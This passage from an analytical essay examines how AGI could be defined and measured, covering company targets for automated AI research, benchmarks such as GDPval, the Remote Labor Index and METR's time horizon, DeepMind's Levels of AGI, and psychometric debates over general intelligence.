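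Companies also compete over benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to outdo each other on METR's measure of task length. But a high score soon stops being a useful aim. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), found that models reach top scores within months on tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years.

High benchmark scores have misled people before. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models were beating humans on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. According to Lee, high scores may continue to mislead because most benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks with easily verified answers, whereas at work it is often unclear what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree about whether somebody did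 it well.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

Some companies are pursuing a narrower goal than AGI, which is to automate AI research. According to The Information, Pachocki predicted on a livestream in autumn 2025 that OpenAI would have systems at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and more advanced ones by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first target "according to our measurements". The company defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

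This is closer to an operational definition than the charter is, because it specifies a field, a kind of worker, a length of task and a condition (human direction). But it doesn't set a required success rate, so a system that finished one such task in ten would fit the wording, as would one that finished nine in ten.

Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its staff use AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Such heavy use shows that researchers find the agents worth running, but it doesn't show how much useful work the agents produce.

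The success rates are more relevant, and OpenAI reports that they generally rose between January and July. But an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. These interventions do not refute OpenAI's claim, because the definition allows human direction. However, the definition does not limit how much direction is allowed, so it would have been hard for any result to refute the claim. OpenAI was also judging its own work.

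OpenAI has set a 2028 date for an automated AI researcher but defines the system less precisely. It describes a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as intended). Fortune (2026) adds that the system would be able to set its own research questions. This would distinguish it from the intern, but an observer would need to know how good the questions had to be, since current models can already list research questions on request. OpenAI also leaves open how far beyond this it wants to go. It says that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human help, and that a rapid version may not be something to pursue.

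### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic has published a measure of the same process without setting a target value. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, presents an R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's research and development tasks on a scale that Epoch AI devised. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

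Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders have reason to want them checked. The company says it plans to let independent evaluators monitor the figures.

The share of work that Claude leads also does not measure how much faster research goes. If those tasks had once taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, with everything else unchanged, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude also speeds up work that it does not lead, so the true figure could be higher, but it cannot be calculated from the index.

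An outside check suggests that it is higher. METR spent about 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees with access to the best internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. People may overestimate their own gains, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

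KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR's estimate applies to what METR calls "well specified tasks". The estimate therefore does not establish how fast the models are improving at the vaguer work that Lee describes. Other researchers cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

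The top of the scale, where a model designs and trains its successor without human involvement, would be a clearer target than AGI because an auditor with full access could confirm from the records that it had been reached. Such a system might still be unable to run a school or manage a building site, so it would not necessarily be general.

Individual training runs are therefore the most precisely specified parts of the work. Engineers can predict the loss that a given training budget should produce and compare it with the result, and they can check whether reward is rising on a chosen set of tasks. The goal of an automated researcher has a deadline and a description of the job, but no threshold for success. None of the five companies has published a procedure that its engineers could use to decide when to stop working towards AGI.

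## Can AGI be defined by the tasks and jobs a system can do?

Developers could decide when to stop without a theory of intelligence by listing the work that people do, testing how much of it a system can do equally well, and setting a pass mark. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an early form of this idea in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* His "employment test" would require programs to perform the jobs that people ordinarily hold, and researchers would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably.

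Nilsson argued that a machine with human-level intelligence would be able to do most paid work. But doing most paid work may not require human-level intelligence, because engineers could build a separate program for each job. Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach, much as they train new employees, but his measure, the fraction of jobs that machines can do, would be the same for one teachable system as for a thousand specialised ones that did the same jobs. The fraction also depends on how people count jobs.

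### What "most economically valuable work" leaves open

OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted this phrase that April as OpenAI's new mission. Sam Altman's 2026 principles put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but the charter is still the usual starting point for economic definitions.

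Almost every word of the definition needs to be made more precise. "Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost, and a system may beat people on price while doing slightly worse work. "Humans" leaves open which people the system is compared with, and "highly autonomous" leaves open how much supervision is allowed. "Economically valuable" excludes unpaid work, such as caring for one's own children. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, adds that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined economic value, though they can show up indirectly in book sales or a chief executive's success.

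"Most" causes the greatest difficulty, because it needs a unit. Suppose an economy has 100 workers in three jobs:

| Job | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse packer | 60 | $30,000 | $1.8 million |
| Bookkeeper | 30 | $60,000 | $1.8 million |
| Corporate lawyer | 10 | $300,000 | $3.0 million |

An AI that outperforms the bookkeepers and the lawyers covers two of the three occupations and 73% of all pay ($4.8 million out of $6.6 million), but only 40% of the workers. Whether it outperforms humans at "most" work depends on whether one counts occupations, dollars or people. An AI that outperformed the packers and the lawyers would cover a majority on all three counts. But the charter doesn't specify a unit, so when the three counts give different answers, whoever applies the charter can choose the answer they prefer.

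Another problem with counting by pay is that AI can change what people earn. Suppose competition from the AI cut the pay of bookkeepers and lawyers by 90% and nobody changed jobs. Those two occupations would then earn $480,000 out of a total of $2.28 million. The work the AI can do would have fallen from nearly three-quarters of the economy's pay before its release to 21% afterwards, with no change in its abilities. A definition that weights work by pay therefore has to specify which year's wages it uses.

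### The Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues wanted a definition that avoided such problems. They reviewed nine earlier accounts of AGI and related ideas, including OpenAI's charter and Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in a written conversation. From these they drew six principles:

1. A definition should concern what a system can do and not how it does it, so an AGI need not think like a human or be conscious.
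2. It should take account of both generality and performance, DeepMind's terms for breadth and level.
3. It should require cognitive tasks and also metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks.
4. Showing that a system can do the tasks should be enough, whether or not anyone deploys it.
5. The tests should resemble things that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score automatically.
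6. The definition should mark stages on the path to AGI as well as an endpoint.

The resulting grid has six levels of performance and two columns, for narrow and general systems. The examples are DeepMind's own and mostly date from 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
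| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
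| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

A system at the 90th percentile does a task better than 90 out of 100 people in the reference group. From Level 2 upwards, that group consists of adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, for example, it consists of people who are literate and fluent in English. This specifies the comparison group, which the charter leaves open, and avoids the low bar that the median adult would set for specialised work.

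A general system's overall rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT to be Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore called it an "Emerging AGI". In their view, "Competent AGI" is closest to what many earlier writers meant by AGI, whereas the charter's threshold is nearer to "Exceptional AGI". The charter's wording is ambiguous, since a system that beat the median worker at most paid work would also "outperform humans" in an ordinary sense.

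Morris and colleagues define the levels in their grid but provide no list of tasks and decline to say what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. The share chosen can change a system's rating. A system that reaches the median on 85 tasks out of 100 is a Competent AGI if the pass mark is 80%, but still an Emerging AGI if it is 90%.

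Without a test, people can easily slip from one reference group to another. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. By their own definition, it should have to beat 90% of people who can draw to earn that rating. They describe their placing of examples as approximate, so this does not discredit the framework, but it shows how much a rating depends on the rater's judgement.

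Measuring the higher percentiles would be expensive because testers would need several hundred skilled people for each task. With only 50 skilled translators, for example, a system at the 98th percentile has a 36% chance of beating them all (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), so that result can't establish that a system has reached the 99th. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which treats the Levels as a first step, says existing benchmarks still lack robust comparisons with human performance.

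Morris and colleagues propose that testers keep adding new tasks to the test, since nobody can list in advance everything a general system should be able to do. This would also make it harder for developers to succeed by building a collection of specialised programs that covered a published list, as they could with Nilsson's fraction.

### Autonomy and degrees of generality

The Levels put autonomy on a separate scale from the grid, one that describes how people use a system. At Autonomy Level 0, a person works without AI. At Levels 1 to 4, the AI is successively a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert that leads the work with human guidance. At Level 5, it is a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make higher levels possible, but users may have good reasons to choose a lower one. For example, a teacher may want pupils to write an essay without any help.

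Because of this separation, DeepMind's grid and the charter can classify the same system differently. Suppose a hospital has a system that could do most cognitive work better than its staff, but the hospital requires a doctor to approve every step. The system would still be an AGI on DeepMind's grid, but it might not qualify under the charter because it would not be operating with much autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate such systems, reports an argument that supports DeepMind's choice: designers can set a system's autonomy independently of its capability, so a high score on a capability test does not show how much the system involves its users.

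Generality, on the other hand, has only two values in the grid, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that it comes in degrees, and that people need to know how general a system is in order to forecast its effects. They propose five grades, with a zero for systems that can do nothing in any domain:

- G.1: the system masters one task and cannot transfer the skill even to closely related ones.
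- G.2: it masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: it works across several domains that call for different mental abilities, such as language and logic.
- G.4: it works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do every human cognitive task in every domain.

The grades separate AlphaGo (G.1) from a Waymo self-driving car (G.2), both of which would be narrow on DeepMind's grid. They separate general systems less well. ChatGPT-3.5 and the considerably more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet both receive G.3, because that grade covers everything from a few domains to almost half of them. G.4 depends on what counts as a domain, so it has the same problem as the charter's "most". The grades also don't specify how well a system must do a task.

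The objection applies more to the grid's two columns than to the idea behind them. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance, which is a matter of degree. Testers could report that range directly, for instance by saying that a system is at least Competent on 60% of tasks and at least Expert on 20%. This would preserve both properties, but a single verdict would still require a pass mark and a task list.

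### Office tasks and freelance projects

Several groups have tried to supply the missing tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that OpenAI built from professional work. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP and picked the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

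The professional's finished product is the human baseline. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared that product with a model's version without being told which was which. In the results published in October 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

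Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, instead tested AI systems on 240 whole freelance projects, including animations, architectural designs, games and data analyses. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects had taken people 28.9 hours on average (the median was 11.5) and had cost about $144,000 in total. Each included the original brief and the freelancer's finished work, which again served as the human baseline. Three evaluators decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. The best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

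Both sets of results date from October 2025, so they leave out every model released in 2026 and can't show how much work current systems can do. They still show how much a system's measured performance depends on which work the testers sample. GPT-5, which both groups tested, had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the freelance projects.

The freelance projects were longer than GDPval's tasks, and many required the system to produce and check images, sound or three-dimensional models. Almost half of the AI versions were of poor quality and more than a third were incomplete (one common fault was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes). Most of GDPval's tasks called for documents, and the request contained everything the model needed to know. Both are samples of "economically valuable work", and the charter gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

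The Remote Labor Index also gives a real example of the problem with "most", because two systems rank differently by number of projects and by dollar value. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%), but the projects GPT-5 completed were worth more in total ($1,180 against $858). These totals are so small that one or two projects could reverse either ranking. A much larger test could still rank the systems differently by number and by value if one of them did better at the expensive work.

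### METR's time horizon

METR measures how long a task can be before a model starts to fail. For each task in its collection, most of which involve software, it estimates how long a skilled person needs. This human time is the baseline, and the model may finish much faster. METR then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a simplified form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

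p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon. If *h* is 16 hours and β is 1, for example, the model completes 80% of four-hour tasks and a third of 32-hour tasks. An employer might find a 50% success rate far too low, so METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which in this example would be four hours.

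METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, but the rise since GPT-5 is much larger.

METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails. Few of its tasks are that long, and the best models now complete many of the hardest ones, so the estimate depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve beyond them. In June, METR also said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

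This ceiling matters for METR's own definition of AGI, which requires expert-level work on projects that last months. One month of full-time work is about 160 hours, ten times the longest horizon METR can measure reliably. Measuring horizons that long would be slow and costly, since timing three experts on a single month-long task would take 480 hours of skilled labour. Even then, a horizon measured mainly on software tasks would not directly show whether the system could run a legal department.

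### Doing a task and replacing a worker

Lee's point that most benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks, unlike real jobs, also applies to GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. GDPval leaves out tasks that require communication between people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve teamwork or dealing with the client. Mazeika and colleagues accept that a system could complete every project in the index and still be worse than humans at other kinds of remote work.

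Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this gap by cutting their requests to 42% of the original length on average. These shorter requests left out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. A human newcomer would also do worse with poor instructions, and the experiment had no human comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the drop is specific to AI.

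They also estimated what happens when a professional uses the model and checks its work. If the result is not good enough, the professional does the task from scratch. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R is the time needed to review the result, w is the model's win rate and H is the time the professional would need alone. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109 minutes, w was 0.39 and H was 404 minutes. That gives about 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced its version 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it this way made the work only 1.12 times as fast.

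If GPT-5 had won every comparison, the formula would give 113.5 minutes, and the work would go about 3.6 times as fast. Review would take nearly all of the remaining time. A better model could save much more time than this, because professionals would check less as they came to trust it. The formula also omits the time supervisors spend checking human work. But whether anyone can safely stop checking the model's work depends on rare, serious errors, which a win rate does not measure. When experts re-examined the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of its outputs as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use.

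Doing tasks well is therefore not sufficient for replacing a worker, and it is not necessary either. With self-checkout machines, a supermarket's customers scan their own shopping, so the shop needs fewer cashiers even though the machines could not do a cashier's job.

A broad test of jobs can still be good evidence of general ability. Mazeika and colleagues compare AI with the electronic calculator, which took over the work of people employed to do arithmetic but could not do the jobs they moved on to. They argue that a system able to automate all current remote work, without having been fitted to the test, would probably have many human mental skills and could take on new jobs as they arose. The argument depends on the system not having been fitted to the test, which is partly why they keep 230 of their 240 projects private.

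### Leaving out physical work

Nilsson's test included physical jobs, but most later definitions and benchmarks exclude them. Morris and colleagues note that robots lag behind other kinds of AI, and treat physical ability as something that adds to a system's generality but isn't required. Leaving it optional is reasonable if AGI is about intelligence, since a person who becomes paralysed does not become less intelligent. Morris and colleagues allow that experience of the physical world may be necessary for some cognitive tasks. If so, a system without that experience would fail a test of those tasks, and the definition would not have to mention bodies.

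The case for excluding physical work is weaker when the definition is about the economy. In the three-job example, the AI covers 40% of the workers. If the definition excludes physical work, the calculation leaves out the warehouse packers, and the same AI covers 100% of the workers, occupations and pay. The charter does not say whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include it, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021, but the closure is only indirect evidence about a definition written three years earlier.

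Many jobs are also partly physical. A hospital could not replace a nurse with a system that matched her only at paperwork, for example. GDPval counts an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks are digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. Up to 40% of the work in an occupation it covers may therefore be non-digital work that it doesn't test.

### Ability and adoption

Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are already AGI against several kinds of definition, and could not settle it under the economic ones because evidence on labour substitution was missing. Statistics on how many workers AI has replaced, seemingly the most direct evidence for an economic definition, would reflect much besides what the system can do. A law may require a human signature, customers may prefer to deal with a person, or a firm may take years to reorganise its work. In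 an expert survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people is about seventy years before the date at which respondents gave even odds of full automation.

Adoption can also make a system look more capable than it is, as with the self-checkout machine. A profit threshold, such as the $100 billion in one definition of AGI, can make a system look either more or less capable than it is. Morris and colleagues therefore count what a system could do rather than what people have let it do. This solves the adoption problem but makes evidence harder to get, since someone must show that a system could do a job it isn't doing.

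Employers could produce that evidence on a small scale. Testers could draw jobs at random from a national list, weighted by the number of people who do each one. They would place the system in a few hundred jobs for six months, with the same instructions, tools and supervision that a new employee gets. Independent assessors would compare its results with those of human recruits. This trial would come close to Nilsson's original test and would not depend on how quickly the rest of the economy adopted the system. It would be expensive, and for jobs such as surgery it would be unsafe without close supervision, which would change the conditions of the test. The testers would still have to choose in advance whether "most" meant most workers, most occupations or most pay.

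## Is there an agreed definition of human intelligence, and does AGI need one?

Psychologists have argued over the definition of intelligence for more than a century, but they agree about more than this suggests, and several definitions of AGI do not depend on the points they dispute. Some writers conclude from the dispute that AGI cannot have an agreed definition either. A trial that placed AI systems in ordinary jobs could show how much human work they can do, but a sceptic could accept the result and still deny that the systems were intelligent. Settling that disagreement seems to require a definition of intelligence.

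### A century of definitions

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading researchers what intelligence was and how to measure it. It published fourteen answers, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Edward Thorndike, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement* (1921), defined intellect as "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". Lewis Terman equated intelligence with abstract thinking. Others emphasised the ability to learn or adapt, and some included qualities such as perseverance.

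Thorndike did not think a sharp boundary around intellect was worth much effort. He expected people who sorted behaviour into intellect, character, skill and so on to agree about perhaps 90% of cases, but very seldom if the divisions had to be absolute.

Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with two dozen theorists, who each gave a somewhat different definition. An American Psychological Association task force then reviewed the field in *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns* (Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, 1996) and reported that no concept of intelligence "commands universal assent". The task force did not find this alarming, because scientific research rarely begins with agreed definitions, though it may eventually produce them.

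*Human Abilities* (Sternberg and Kaufman, 1998) points out that experts at both the 1921 and 1986 symposia stressed learning and adapting to the environment. The main addition in 1986 was metacognition, the ability to understand and control one's own thinking.

In December 1994, 52 researchers did agree on a wording. They signed Linda Gottfredson's *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (1994), a statement in the Wall Street Journal during a public row over *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and social class in America. The signatories described intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience, and held that intelligence tests measure it well. They added that the tests do not measure creativity or character. (The statement also suggested that genes might partly explain average differences in test scores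 between racial groups. Mainstream science now rejects that view, but the definition does not depend on it.)

Gottfredson later reported that she had invited 131 academics to sign and that 100 replied in time. Of the 48 who declined, only seven said the statement did not represent the mainstream, and four explicitly rejected its concept of general intelligence. Others did not know whether it was mainstream, disliked the format or feared the controversy. The signatures are weak evidence of opinion across the field, because Gottfredson chose whom to invite and gave them no chance to revise the text.

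Of these sources, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) makes the most optimistic case for a shared definition. It lists 71 definitions, 35 from psychologists, 18 from AI researchers and 18 from dictionaries and other collective sources. Legg and Hutter argue that many of these express the same idea in different words, and condense them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

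Legg and Hutter's summary is closer to the AI researchers' definitions than to the psychologists'. Half of the AI researchers' definitions mention goals by name, but only two of the psychologists' 35 do. Psychologists more often listed mental abilities, such as judgement, memory and abstraction. Legg and Hutter say their wording implicitly includes abilities such as learning and understanding, since an agent would need them to succeed in many environments.

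Definitions also vary between cultures. According to Sternberg and Kaufman, Chewa adults in Zambia consider cooperativeness and social responsibility important to intelligence. In one study in San Jose, California, teachers and some groups of parents put more weight on cognitive skills than on social ones. The more closely a group's parents shared the teachers' idea of intelligence, the better that group's children did at school.

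Most of these experts would therefore count reasoning, learning and adapting as intelligence. They disagree about what else to include, such as practical knowledge and social skill, and about whether intelligence is one ability or many.

### What the test scores show

Psychologists agree much more about the results of mental tests, such as defining words or completing a series of pictures, than about the definition of intelligence. The correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely people's scores on two tests are related. It is 0 when one score does not help predict the other and 1 when it predicts the other perfectly. Correlations between mental tests are almost always positive, which psychologists call the positive manifold.

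Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, *g*. Researchers now often estimate *g* with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between people. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, this sum accounts for a share of

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

of the variation. With ten tests that correlate at 0.5, the share is 55%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40–60% as typical of human test batteries. The rest reflects measurement error and the fact that one person may be better with words and another with shapes.

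Some tests correlate especially closely with each other, which suggests narrower groups of abilities. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges these in a hierarchy. The bottom level contains more than 70 narrow abilities, which John Carroll identified in a large review of earlier studies. The next level contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned). Carroll put *g*, a single general factor, at the top, but John Horn, another of the theory's founders, rejected the idea of such a factor.

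### Different causes for the same correlations

The hierarchy summarizes test scores, and psychologists still dispute what produces the pattern. Spearman thought *g* was a kind of mental energy, and others have linked it to the speed of the brain. On these views, people differ in one underlying property that affects all their scores.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations between test scores could arise without any such property. Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes and each test uses a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 processes. If each score is the sum of the processes used, the tests will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5, even though nothing affects all 100 processes.

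According to process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, most intelligence tests draw on the processes that control attention and working memory, along with others specific to words, numbers or shapes. A weakness in attention control or working memory would therefore lower a person's scores on many tests.

Mutualism, proposed by Han van der Maas and colleagues in 2006, explains the correlations by how abilities develop. A child with a larger vocabulary can learn more from lessons in arithmetic, and better reasoning helps the child to work out new words. In a simple version, two abilities *x* and *y* have separate limits, K₁ and K₂, and each ability raises the other:

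*x* = K₁ + 0.3*y* and *y* = K₂ + 0.3*x*

If K₁ and K₂ vary equally between children but are unrelated, *x* and *y* will still correlate at 0.6/1.09, or about 0.55. A tester would find a general factor even though there was none at the start.

Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a real capacity that causes it. Few researchers doubt that the pattern exists, but supporters of mutualism and process overlap theory reject psychological *g*. They treat *g* much as economists treat a price index, which summarises thousands of prices but doesn't cause them.

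IQ scores predict school grades and job performance to some extent, but all the explanations above are compatible with that. Neisser and colleagues report that IQ scores correlate with school grades at about 0.5, so they account for about 25% of the variation in grades (0.5²). The scores account for about 29% of the variation in job performance, after a correction for unreliable measures of performance. A score that sums up many overlapping processes could predict grades as well as one that measures a single capacity.

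A factor can also predict an outcome without measuring intelligence. Parents' social and economic position is not a measure of their children's intelligence, but according to the same review, it accounts for about a third of the variation in young adults' social status, while IQ scores account for about a quarter. IQ can also fail to predict skilled thinking in a particular field. A study of expert racetrack gamblers found that the best of them weighed as many as seven variables together, but that their performance did not correlate with IQ.

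### When the test-taker is a machine

A test can also measure different things in different groups. Robert Serpell asked Zambian and English children to copy patterns in wire, in clay and with pencil and paper. The Zambian children did better in wire, which they were used to, and the English children did better on paper. The two groups did equally well in clay. A researcher who had used only paper would have wrongly concluded that the English children were better at copying patterns.

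Psychologists guard against this by checking for measurement invariance. A test has this property if people with the same amount of a trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) expresses the condition as

F(*x* | *w*, *v*) = F(*x* | *w*)

where F is the probability distribution of the score *x*, *w* is the amount of the trait and *v* is the group. Once a tester knows *w*, learning *v* gives no further help in predicting the score.

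*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) treats invariance as a necessary condition for comparing people with models, because without it equal scores do not show equal ability. Invariance means that scores relate to ability in the same way in both groups. Suppose that a person with reasoning ability *w* scores 2*w* on a test, while a language model with the same ability scores 40 + *w* because it has memorised some of the answers. A person and a model that both score 60 would then have reasoning abilities of 30 and 20.

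Much of the direct evidence comes from personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Florian Dorner and colleagues gave three language models a standard questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, as if someone claimed to be both talkative and quiet. Their answers also did not fall into the five groups that human answers form, even where a standard check of the questionnaire's internal consistency gave good results.

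*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on human tests of sexism, racism and morality with the models' behaviour in practical tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and some correlations were negative.

These results do not show that ability tests fail in the same way, because a mathematics question has a right answer and a model cannot earn marks by agreeing with everything. But ability tests have other problems. For example, psychologists test short-term memory by reading out digits and asking the person to repeat them in reverse. A language model still has the digits in its input when it answers, so it is more like someone copying them from a sheet of paper. A perfect score would be poor evidence that the model had the ability the test measures in people.

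### Is there a general factor in language models?

Some researchers have looked for a general factor in language models by treating them like people taking a battery of tests. Ilić and Gignac found in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) that models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer set of models. Krakauer also examined whether the factor had changed over time.

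| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, models with complete results | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The first two samples are large enough to show that a general factor existed among the models tested. The apparent decline that Krakauer reports after September 2024 is much less certain, because it depends on four models. He suggests that models trained to reason step by step had begun to specialise, but describes his results as provisional.

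The factor explains more of the variation in scores than the 40–60% typical of people, but this does not mean that models are more generally intelligent. If a psychologist tested children aged four to sixteen as one group, the older ones would do better at nearly everything, and the scores would produce a very strong general factor that mostly reflected age. Similarly, later language models usually have more computing power and better training. On Krakauer's scale of general ability, which runs from 0 to 100 within his sample, Llama 2, from July 2023, scores 0, GPT-4 scores 58, and o1-preview, from September 2024, scores 100.

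Ilić and Gignac likewise declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence. Their benchmarks resembled one another more than the tests in a human battery do, which may have inflated the factor. They also expected true AGI to be evident on spatial tests as well as verbal ones. They preferred the term "artificial general achievement" because the results seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

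Krakauer argues that progress towards AGI should appear as a single factor that explains more and more of the results. This does not follow, because a general factor describes differences between members of a group, while most definitions of AGI set a level that one system must reach. A group of very weak models could have a strong general factor. If every model answered every question correctly, their scores would not vary, and there would be no factor to find.

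### Does AGI need a definition of intelligence?

The argument that AGI has no definition because intelligence has none can be set out in four steps:

1. An AGI is a machine with general intelligence.
2. There is no agreed definition of intelligence.
3. A term cannot have an agreed definition unless its parts have one.
4. Therefore AGI cannot have an agreed definition.

Bui (2025) argues in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* that an account of AGI first needs a satisfactory account of AI, and so of intelligence.

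Experts don't agree on a definition of human intelligence, but most include reasoning and learning. In *Can We Define Intelligence?* (2016), a discussion with Haier and Sternberg, James Flynn said that the psychologist Arthur Jensen had been mistaken to reject the concept of intelligence for lack of consensus and direct measurement.

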